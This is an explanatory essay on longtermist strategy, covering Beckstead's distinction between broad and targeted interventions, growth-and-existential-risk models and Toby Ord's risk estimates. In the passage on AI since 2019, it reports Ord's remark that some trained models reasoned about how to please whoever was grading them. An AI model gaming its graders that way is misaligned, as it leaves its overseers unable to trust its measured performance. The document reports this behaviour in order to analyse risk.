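# Broad Improvement or Targeted Risk Reduction: How Longtermists Should Try to Shape the Future

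## 2013: Beckstead's distinction between broad and targeted work

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do now. People held this view before it had that name. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a philosophy paper that set out the view under that name, describes the usual neglect of the very long-term future as "a grave moral error". People who agree can still disagree about what to do. Some want to make the world richer, wiser and better governed, and trust later generations to handle whatever problems arise. Others want to identify the few events that could ruin the future and work directly on reducing those risks.

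They have in mind existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for treating these risks as special. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all future human history. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years.

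In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, argued that every year of delay in settling the universe prevents a vast number of possible happy lives. But he concluded, in the abstract that *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste* reproduces, that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development, not its pace. Extinction would lose everything that would have followed, which is far more than the year lost to a year's delay.

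### Proximate benefits, faster development and changed trajectories

Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), turned this line of thought into a systematic argument. Beckstead estimates the value of history by dividing it into long periods, such as centuries, scoring each one and adding up the scores. This method rests on four assumptions. First, a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one. Second, the value a period adds does not depend on how other periods went. Third, a period counts the same whenever it occurs. Fourth, an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To motivate the second assumption, Beckstead imagines world leaders who are about to pay for an asteroid defense when they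 learn that a great civilization flourished long ago in an unreachable region of the universe. It would be strange for them to decide that the defense now matters less because there has already been plenty of value.

Philosophers dispute all these premises, particularly that creating additional happy people is good and that it is worth staking a lot on small probabilities. Beckstead spends most of the thesis on those two disputes. But the broad and targeted camps can both accept his premises, and they divide over his account of how anyone could affect the far future.

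Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child's better life is a proximate benefit, meaning one that is short-run and fairly predictable. The cure also has ripple effects, which are indirect consequences that spread to other people and later generations. The parents have more time, the child grows up to be a more productive worker, and the people they deal with gain a little too. If these gains compound, as economic growth has since the Industrial Revolution, they may eventually far exceed the benefit to the child.

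Many ripple effects speed up development, moving the world faster along the path it would have taken anyway. Beckstead's example is Edison's light bulb, which someone else would have invented a bit later. A trajectory change is a lasting change in the path itself. Beckstead suggests thinking of the trajectory as a collection of graphs of wealth, happiness, technology or culture over time. Speeding up development shifts the curves to the left, while a trajectory change alters their shape. The writing of the US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because a particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have been a different document, and it is now hard to alter. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme case of a trajectory change.

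Beckstead disagrees here with Bostrom, who had proposed as a rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He objects that a shift in values or social norms might make the entire future a thousandth better without preventing a catastrophe, and might be much easier to bring about. Whether that matters depends on what advanced civilizations are like. If any society that survives with decent values ends up close to the best achievable state, small improvements make little lasting difference and existential risk is nearly all that matters. Such improvements matter more if there are many stable end states of differing quality.

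Much later, Forethought's *Better Futures* developed Beckstead's point with a numerical example. In it, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. The numbers are hypothetical, and they measure the size of each problem, not how hard it is to solve.

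Nobody can plan small trajectory changes in detail, either. Beckstead remarks that no one could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. He concludes that the promising ways to produce such changes may be highly indirect, such as improving education, science, politics and moral upbringing. He allows that, in general, if people today could fix some future problem, people in the future could probably fix it themselves, except where values have shifted so that nobody later sees a problem, or where a bad convention has become too hard to replace.

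Later writers took from Beckstead the distinction between broad and targeted interventions, which lie at opposite ends of a spectrum. Very broad interventions get their long-run value from ripple effects that nobody can foresee; his example is improving education for talented youth. Targeted interventions aim at a specific long-run effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in the middle. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), Beckstead described the choice as between focusing on specific pivotal challenges and strengthening humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones.

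Beckstead did not say which end of the spectrum was better. "Currently no one knows," he wrote, how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach, or even how positive they are. He thought that if targeted work is best, most people's idea of doing good is badly mistaken. If broad work is best, conventional good works look better, but they need to be re-ranked by their ripple effects. He tentatively concluded that reducing suffering on factory farms does little to shape the far future. He also thought it plausible that, "other things being equal", saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. That qualification is large, since a given sum of money usually saves far more lives in poor countries.

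### The numbers

Beckstead's arithmetic begins with how long humanity might last. He gives at least a 1% chance to civilization surviving for a billion years, on the grounds that anyone who went below 1% or above 99% would be claiming to know more about the future than people do. If it does survive that long, he gives at least a 1% chance to its settling other star systems and lasting until the longest-lived stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. So the expected future is at least

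1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth a millionth of 10 billion years, or 10,000 expected years of civilization. For comparison, Beckstead supposes that a dramatic worldwide victory for ordinary good works would make the present century go twice as well. That is like adding one century, a hundredth as much. Speeding up development, considered only as reaching the same outcomes sooner, does no better, because he thinks a realistic speed-up would amount to decades at best.

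As evidence that a one-in-a-million reduction is feasible, Beckstead points to things people have already done. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, governments have cut their nuclear arsenals, and health agencies run disease surveillance that would speed up the response to a pandemic. It seems fair to think that some projects could achieve a reduction this large, though he gives no estimate for any single one.

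The 1% figures are judgments about reasonable betting odds, not based on frequency data, and the first comparison depends heavily on them. For someone who thinks the very long future is a thousand times less likely, the same reduction in risk adds only 10 expected years, so doubling the value of the present century is better.

All of this leaves out the ripple effects of going faster, and Beckstead thinks those could be large. Economic and scientific progress got the asteroids tracked sooner. It might also carry civilization past its dependence on some scarce resource before the resource runs out. His worked example is nuclear war. Suppose that over the next hundred years there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. The risk of extinction by this route is then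 one in a million. Suppose also that the world could get through this dangerous stretch in 99 years instead of 100, and that this lowers the chance of the initial war by a hundredth of itself. Then the speed-up cuts extinction risk by

1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁸,

and 10⁻⁸ × 10 billion years = 100 expected years. A single year of faster development is worth a hundred years, nearly all of it through the effect on extinction risk.

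The example depends on a danger that builds up with every year spent in a bad situation and ends when better technology or institutions arrive. If the danger comes from inventing something, speeding up doesn't shorten the exposure and may leave less time to prepare. Beckstead concedes the point in general terms. He says someone else might do a similar calculation and find that speeding up by a year loses a hundred expected years, and "I'm open to that." But he thinks the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. So he is fairly confident that growth has a big effect on existential risk, but has no settled view on whether that effect is good.

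The hundredfold difference between 10,000 years and 100 years comes from the two reductions in risk that Beckstead chose for his examples, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. He doesn't estimate the resources needed to achieve either one, so the examples can't show whether targeted work is better than broad work. Speeding up the entire world by a year would be an enormous undertaking, while cutting extinction risk by one in a million might take a vast international program or one well-drafted treaty. The 10,000 years would also be just as valuable if they came from broad work, since a general decline in war between states reduces existential risk, just as a telescope does.

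### Many paths or many steps

Broad and targeted work are hard to compare partly because "broad" has more than one meaning. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the number of causal paths between an action and its intended result from the number of causal steps along each path. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk in many ways, each through a long sequence of events. Handing out bed nets works through few paths, each with few steps. A family receives a net and hangs it up, and the mosquitoes can't bite.

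The number of paths by which a plan could succeed and the number of steps it involves can vary independently, and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed using "broad" and "narrow" for the former and "direct" and "indirect" for the latter. He was particularly suspicious of plans that are narrow and indirect, because their success depends on one long chain of steps. If such a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the plan has about a 33% chance of success, and a single mistake in the reasoning can reduce that to zero. He would therefore require stronger evidence for narrow plans. He thought this evidence should be feasible to gather, though it might not be for a broad plan with widespread effects.

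Robert Wiblin's essay *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?* lists further ways to draw the distinction, including whether a plan works in a wide variety of possible futures or only in one unlikely one. Beckstead's own definition uses a different criterion, whether anyone can foresee the benefits. Arguments for one sense of "broad" often do not apply to another. For example, having many paths protects a plan against the failure of any one of them, but does not guarantee that the effects along those paths are good on balance.

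### The argument from history

Several people independently argued for broad work by imagining a well-meaning person in the past who tries to help the distant future. In Beckstead's version, someone in 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and decides that people in the future should have rapid long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would waste his time. Beckstead thinks he would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and let his successors invent the telephone.

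Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of most of modern economics, physics, biology, game theory or the theory of computation. This altruist would almost certainly pick the wrong specific issue, but he might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom would matter. Tomasik infers that these may still be among the best things to promote. Gwern Branwen gives a harsher example in a 2014 passage quoted in *Broad vs. narrow interventions*. An Englishman in 1500 decides that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important task, and spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. He could have made a small but real contribution, through work, investment or scientific discovery, to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and space programs.

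These stories support different priorities. Branwen's Englishman should have promoted economic growth. Tomasik leaves growth and technology off his list of robustly good causes because he is unsure whether faster technology is good or bad. He wants wisdom to advance faster than power. So even someone convinced that history favors broad work has to choose between promoting growth and improving judgment, which could conflict.

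They are also thought experiments by people who know how things turned out. Nobody had counted how broad and narrow efforts fared in the historical record. The growth that produced vaccines also produced nuclear weapons, but Branwen's account lists only the benefits. Toby Ord later objected that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies that did not exist before the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work now has real risks to address.

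Beckstead attached three conditions to his story: later generations must want the thing in question, they must be vastly better at producing it, and there must be no very effective way of working on it directly now. He was discussing infinitely valuable outcomes at that point in the thesis. The conditions hold for telephones, but not for an extinction risk in the coming decades, because there may be no later generations to take over the problem. The argument from history is therefore a much stronger case for leaving distant opportunities to later generations than for leaving near dangers to them.

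### Superintelligence as a bottleneck

Around the same time, people concerned about advanced AI argued for targeted work on the grounds that an altruist in 2013, unlike one in 1800, could identify the pivotal event of the coming centuries. They assumed that someone would eventually build machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, unless civilization collapsed first, and that the system's aims would fix the course of events for a very long time. If so, almost any influence that people now have on the far future must come through their influence on how that system comes about. Some of the argument's defenders, many of them close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the problem, saw the outcome as pass or fail, which would leave little room for the modest trajectory changes that interested Beckstead.

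Critics questioned the premises, arguing that superintelligence might be extremely hard to build and take a very long time, and that power might end up spread across many systems and institutions instead of resting with one machine. Even if the future does depend on how superintelligence is created, it does not follow that working on it directly is best, because the ripple effects of peace, education and good government might influence how carefully people build it. One advocate of targeted work had met someone who believed that donations to a malaria charity did more for the safe development of AI than research on AI itself. He found this implausible, but admitted that no one understood ripple effects well enough to be sure.

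Tomasik took roughly this position. He expected humanity to develop human-level AI whether he liked it or not, and he wanted better social conditions so that the work could proceed more prudently. In 2008 he had asked people at MIRI, then under a different name, what they were working on. They described mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science that was not obviously better than what good academics did elsewhere. By 2013 he rated MIRI's work among the best being done, but he denied that it was astronomically more valuable than other contributions to human wisdom. He granted that anyone who could guess the right specific area with decent precision would have a great deal of leverage.

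By the time of the *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020), Beckstead was overseeing much of the work on global catastrophic risks at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He came to recommend thinking about AI under the heading of long-term technological and cultural lock-in, rather than as one more global catastrophic risk. Under that heading, AI is a trajectory change that people can foresee, though he had thought that they could not foresee most trajectory changes.

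## 2018 to 2020: the case for growth, and a model of whether growth is safe

Beckstead had no settled view on whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that growth should nonetheless be one of the few goals people refuse to give up, because it greatly benefits future generations.

Cowen gives well-being in the distant future the same weight as well-being today, as he had argued in a 1992 paper with Derek Parfit. Economists usually discount future benefits by a few percent a year. That makes sense for money, which can earn interest, but it has strange results for lives. The politician and economist Andrew Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that at 5% a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

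Without discounting, small differences in growth rates matter a great deal, because growth compounds. After 100 years, an economy growing at 2% a year and one growing at 1% have multiplied their starting size by

1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2 and 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7.

People in the faster economy are then more than two and a half times as rich, although hardly anyone would have noticed the difference in the first year.

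Growth is also Cowen's answer to the problem of unforeseeable ripple effects. Almost any act changes who meets whom, and eventually which people are born, so nobody can add up all the consequences of a policy. He concludes that people should pursue benefits large enough to stand out against this uncertainty, and he thinks sustained growth is one of the few that do. His rule is to maximize the rate of sustainable growth, which excludes booms that end in collapse, while respecting nearly absolute human rights. He measures growth by what he calls Wealth Plus, which includes leisure, household work and the environment as well as market output.

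Cowen admits that the argument needs a horizon that is neither too short nor too long. Compounding does very little over a few years, and over a very long period avoiding catastrophe matters most, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. Suppose growth eventually levels off, and faster growth gets the world to the plateau 500 years sooner. That is half of a 1,000-year future, but only one part in 20,000 of a 10-million-year future. A catastrophe on the way to the plateau would lose all of that future. So a longtermist who expects a very long future can accept Cowen's rule only if growth does not make catastrophe more likely.

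In July 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling for a new discipline, "progress studies". They wanted researchers to find out why some places and periods had advanced so quickly and to use the answers to speed up progress, much as medical researchers study disease in order to treat it. The essay gave a movement its name but did not settle whether faster progress is safe.

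### How risk adds up

Leopold Aschenbrenner drafted a model to address that question the same summer, while he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He announced it in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). In his model, society divides its effort between consumer goods and safety, and risk rises and then falls as society gets richer. His supervisor, the economist Philip Trammell, later rebuilt the model with him.

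Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and

probability of survival = e^(−X).

A hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to 1 over a thousand years, which leaves a survival probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the rate stays at 0.1% forever, the total, X, is infinite and the probability of surviving forever is zero. A civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

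Suppose first that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level then adds to X its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. A level with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year that takes 50 years to pass through adds 0.05 to X, but only 0.025 if the world passes through it twice as fast. The world may reach a more dangerous level sooner, but it was going to pass through that level anyway. In this simple case, faster growth therefore improves humanity's odds, although people living through it would see the danger rise faster than before and might well conclude the opposite.

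A temporary boom can still do harm. If the economy then falls back to its old path, the world has spent extra time at a dangerous level without getting past it any sooner.

Stagnation is worse. Aschenbrenner put it bluntly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

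All this assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain eventually, however low the rate, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. But such a civilization can still last a long time, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that acceleration may shorten its life expectancy. Someone who counts expected years, as Beckstead did, would care about losing a million of them. When Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raised this in 2019, Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity can survive for a very long time are dramatically more valuable than worlds where catastrophe is inevitable. He added that he wanted to think more about the intermediate cases.

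### Why a richer world might buy safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard rate would fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. Technology, A, is the most that society could consume. The planner chooses a fraction x between 0 and 1, and society actually consumes C = Ax. The sacrifice could be spending on pandemic detection, or income that society forgoes by banning a dangerous process. The hazard rate is

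δ = δ̄A^α x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. They set α = 1 and β = 2 in their main example. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the rate to a quarter.

They require β to be greater than α, so the hazard rate would fall if society kept its consumption fixed and devoted all the gains from new technology to safety. In the example, technology doubles and x halves, so the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼ = ½. If β were smaller than α, society could stay safe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

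The planner's willingness to make the sacrifice depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone with consumption C. With γ = 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to about 35% of what it was. The planner can discount the future at any rate above zero, so the result does not depend on governments becoming longtermist.

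Consider giving up 1% of consumption. The cost is 1% of C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). The benefit is a β% reduction in the hazard rate, multiplied by v, the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. The planner keeps giving up consumption until the two are equal, so

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks as consumption grows, while v levels off. The hazard rate then falls exponentially and X is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the numerator stays constant and v grows in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls like 1/t, and X is infinite because the sum of 1/t over all future time is infinite. If γ is below 1, the numerator and v grow at the same rate, and the hazard rate settles at a positive constant. So survival is possible only if γ > 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomic research. That research concerns how people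 respond to ordinary changes in income and wages, so applying it to the survival of the species is a considerable extrapolation.

When society is poor, consumption is worth too much to give up, and the planner accepts every new danger. Later the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises with industrialization and then falls as people become rich enough to want clean air. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. Expecting faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to give up more consumption for safety now.

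### A ten-year leap

In their 2024 example, the economy grows at 2% a year and today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year, a figure they take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The probability of survival from today onward is about 65%. Now suppose that technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead. The world skips a decade of risk, which would have added

0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

to X. The probability of survival rises by a factor of about 1.011, or roughly 0.7 percentage points.

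That benefit is tens of thousands of times larger than the one Beckstead considered. He supposed that a one-year speed-up would cut extinction risk by 10⁻⁸, while here each year cuts it by several hundredths of a percentage point. Most of the difference comes from the level of risk assumed. Beckstead considered only a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from nuclear war over a century, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a one-in-a-thousand risk every year. If existing technology is fairly safe, the benefit is correspondingly smaller.

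The example also unfolds slowly. The hazard rate rises for about another 25 years, and in the long run it falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Commenters on the 2019 draft had already asked about this, since people worried about AI usually thought about the next 20 to 100 years. Over that period, faster growth raised the risk of extinction in Aschenbrenner's graphs. Another commenter who knew the model well conceded that if AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits never materialize. Different parameters could compress the curve into decades, but someone would have to justify them.

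### Danger from invention itself

All the risk discussed so far is state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, as with the risk from nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as running a dangerous experiment in a virology laboratory or switching on an AI whose behavior nobody can predict. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilization. Inventing faster doesn't change how many black balls are in the urn.

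To represent this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed makes the hazard rate 2^ζ times as high but halves the time spent on a given stretch of technology, so the risk from that stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 0.5, the factor is about 0.71, so faster progress reduces risk. When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in Bostrom's urn and in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of dangerous research. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk.

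A planner who responds optimally can raise the threshold from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the parameters above. But the higher threshold applies only once the planner has begun sacrificing consumption for safety, which is about 25 years away in the 2024 example. It also depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and claim only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

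Nobody has measured how much of today's danger is state risk. In the discussion of the 2019 draft, Trammell guessed that most of today's danger comes from existing weapons stockpiles, climate instability and the like. He thought that if the current hazard were 1% per century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. A commenter expected most of the coming danger to come from technologies not yet invented, and so thought that stopping now would prevent much more. Both could be right, since Trammell was talking about the current hazard rate and the commenter about the next hundred years.

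In the newest version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on the growth rate that minimizes risk, which they find is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay in a business newsletter, this rate can be finite if doing more experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. In a simple case, suppose that at speed g, each level of technology contributes s/g of state risk and bg of transition risk, where s and b measure how serious each kind is. The total is smallest at g = √(s/b), which is zero only if s is zero. Growing faster than that increases risk. The formula alone doesn't determine whether the world is now above or below the best speed, since that depends on s and b.

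### When safety does not keep up

Another limit is that the accelerations in the basic model are balanced, with every technology that affects risk arriving sooner, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a timetable of its own:

δ = A(1 + t)⁻², with A = (1 + t)^k.

Here t is time and k sets how fast technology grows. Cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. At k = 0.5 it is 2, so the probability of survival is e⁻², or about 13.5%. At k = 1.5, the probability of survival is zero. Halting technology, at k = 0, would raise it to about 37%, because safety would keep improving while no new threats appeared. Stagnation is fatal in the basic model, where safety measures are a product of growth, but it is the best of these three options in this model, where safety improves without growth.

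Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. On this reasoning, slowing development prolongs exposure to models already in use without making each new step less dangerous, so delay helps only if safety research done in the extra time provides enough protection. In a scenario based on one forecasting group's judgments, doing the safety research first and then resuming development cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, if the research is productive enough.

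### Rival states

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that treating policy as one collective decision amounts to "assuming away approximately all of the problem". In his comment, which another reader reposted under the 2019 announcement, he argued that a single planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, would have prepared for COVID-19 after seeing SARS, and would feel no competitive pressure to rush out dangerous AI. Real countries build such weapons and AI because they fear falling behind each other, and getting richer does not remove that fear. Shulman thought that if countries could cooperate, the world could have both high consumption and very low risk.

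One reply was that governments neglect future generations far more than they neglect foreigners. The United States might pay ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared equally about the rest of the world, but many orders of magnitude more if it stopped discounting its own future. Shulman answered that caring about the long run can make rivalry worse, because it makes control of the future seem more valuable. For example, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists advocated a preemptive war because they feared permanent totalitarianism.

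In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They maintain that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the extra safety that wealth would buy. That condition seems fair, but Shulman was describing exactly such a failure, and present spending suggests he had a point. In a lecture at the University of Tasmania, Leigh cites a calculation by Jones in which people who care nothing for future generations should still be willing to spend more than 8% of GDP on reducing existential risk from AI. Toby Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk, from all sources, at about $100 million a year in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a lot, including the cost of regulation and of work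 aimed at smaller disasters, but it would have to leave out nearly all relevant spending for the true total to approach 8%.

### Consumption or technology

The philosopher David Thorstad had a different complaint about the original model. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considered the model the best argument for thinking that the present danger is temporary. But Aschenbrenner had made risk depend on how much society consumes, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society can reduce its consumption more easily than it can forget how to make a pathogen.

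Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the rebuilt model is robust to this criticism, and it does make the hazard rate depend directly on the level of technology. But part of the objection still applies, because when β is greater than α, a rich enough society can always escape danger by giving up some consumption. That is plausible for reactor safety or disease surveillance, but less so for a weapon that a small group could build cheaply and in secret.

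### Growth or safety spending

Even if growth lowers risk, safety spending might lower it more for the same effort. In 2019, Todd asked Aschenbrenner whether longtermists should expect that the world underspends on safety so much that more safety spending would do much more good than more growth. Aschenbrenner said this could "definitely be the case", but he worried that safety spending might bring only a temporary improvement, while even one year of slightly faster growth leaves people permanently richer and more willing to pay for safety.

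In the 2024 example, a 10% cut in the hazard rate that lasted ten years would raise the probability of survival by about 0.07 percentage points, a tenth of the gain from the ten-year leap. If the cut were permanent, and governments did not relax in response, the gain would be about 2.9 percentage points, four times the gain from the leap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support measures against specific risks that would do little to slow general progress. They also say that their results are not a reason to oppose regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

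## 2020 to 2024: the case for targeting AI and pandemics, and the replies

How much safety spending can achieve depends partly on the size and source of the danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, or about 17%. He gave 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, meaning powerful AI whose goals conflict with human values, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. AI and biotechnology, which researchers can already study, therefore account for about 13 of the 17 percentage points in his estimate.

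The figures are Ord's personal judgments, because there is no record of past civilizations from which to calculate a frequency. He meant them to convey only the right order of magnitude. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, warns that the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good, and argues that scholars should be open about the moral and empirical assumptions in their risk analyses. Ord's ranking could hold despite a large error, since even if he overstated the AI risk tenfold, it would still be ten times his figure for nuclear war. But the ranking only concerns the size of the dangers, not how easily anyone can reduce them.

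In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed his earlier estimates but did not issue new ones. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, and said "none of them have moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst scenario and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme warming. Nuclear risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. He saw many changes affecting the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

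Recent changes in AI show how hard it is to target even a near-term risk. *The Precipice* had focused on agents, systems that act in pursuit of a goal, because the leading systems of 2019 learned by playing games to win. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn to predict text, and Ord thought the book's main scenario no longer directly applied. Developers then added the trial-and-error training used for the earlier systems to language models. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said the resulting models were more like agents again, and that some of them reasoned about how to please whoever was grading them. Anyone who designed safeguards for game-playing systems in 2019 would have had to rethink them twice by 2025.

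Ord also said in that episode that the case for AI risk, which he had called the most speculative in the book, was "certainly less speculative now", though experts still disagreed about it. He did not think disaster was inevitable or necessarily close. According to Wiblin's (2026) summary of a July 2026 interview, Ord thought AI with general human-level abilities could easily be more than a decade away.

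### The argument from neglectedness

Ord replies to the argument from history by saying that today's main risks are recent and human-made. This explains why there are now real risks to target, but it doesn't show that anyone can reduce them, since the Englishman who studied the Devil lacked knowledge as well as a real risk to target.

Ord's second reply, according to *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, is that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. He concludes that people can disagree considerably about the merits of the two and still agree that the next dollar should go to targeted work.

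This relies on diminishing returns. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, discuss a common assumption, that each doubling of spending on a problem brings about the same amount of progress. An extra dollar then achieves

a / S,

where S is what the problem already receives and a measures how well it responds to money. Suppose broad work receives 20,000 times as much as targeted work. A dollar of broad work then does more good only if a is over 20,000 times larger for broad work. That leaves room for a lot of doubt about targeted work, but not for unlimited doubt. If nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, a could be close to zero, and a problem may receive little money because people looked into it and found nothing useful to do. The assumption is also less reliable where spending is very small, as it is here.

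The funding gap is also an average. The total for broad work includes most of the world's spending on schools and laboratories, but donors choose between particular projects, and some broad ones are short of money. Greaves and Tarsney give long-term forecasting and health systems in poor countries as examples. More than half the world's countries fall short of the minimum international standards for health systems. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated that bringing them all up to standard would save more expected lives per dollar than bed nets do, even counting only the reduction in extinction risk. This was true for most of the risk estimates they considered.

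Targeted work has had some successes. Ord says that efforts against climate change have made emissions lower than they would have been, although that cause already gets a lot of attention. Arms control is a better test because the field is small. Ord credits it with helping to persuade the US government to create New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. But the treaty was due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the field's funding, had withdrawn. The example supports Ord's claim that a small amount of money can achieve a lot, but it also shows that such gains may need defending for decades.

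Neglectedness also declines as money arrives. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk, or about $1 billion a year, and that another dollar would do R times as much good there as in the hands of someone in extreme poverty. If each doubling of spending brings a constant benefit, both for risk reduction and for consumption, their assumptions imply that the best share of output to spend on risk, x, satisfies

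x / (1 − x) = R / 4,000.

If R is 10, the best share is about 0.25%, which is 250 times the current level. If R is 10,000, it is about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney think that some longtermists hold views at each end of this range, and that both views are reasonable enough. So neglectedness can be a good reason for much more targeted work now, even if it doesn't settle how much would be enough.

### What an extra year of progress is worth

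Beckstead had distinguished speeding up development from changing its trajectory. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, measures both on the same scale. He plots the value of each year against time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and T the number of years humanity lasts.

Advancing all progress by d years shifts the curve to the left. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the Sun burning out, humanity skips d years at today's level and gets d more years at the final level:

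gain ≈ (v₁ − v₀) × d.

But if humanity ends because of something it invents, progress may bring that forward as well. The extra years at the end then disappear, leaving

gain ≈ −v₀ × d.

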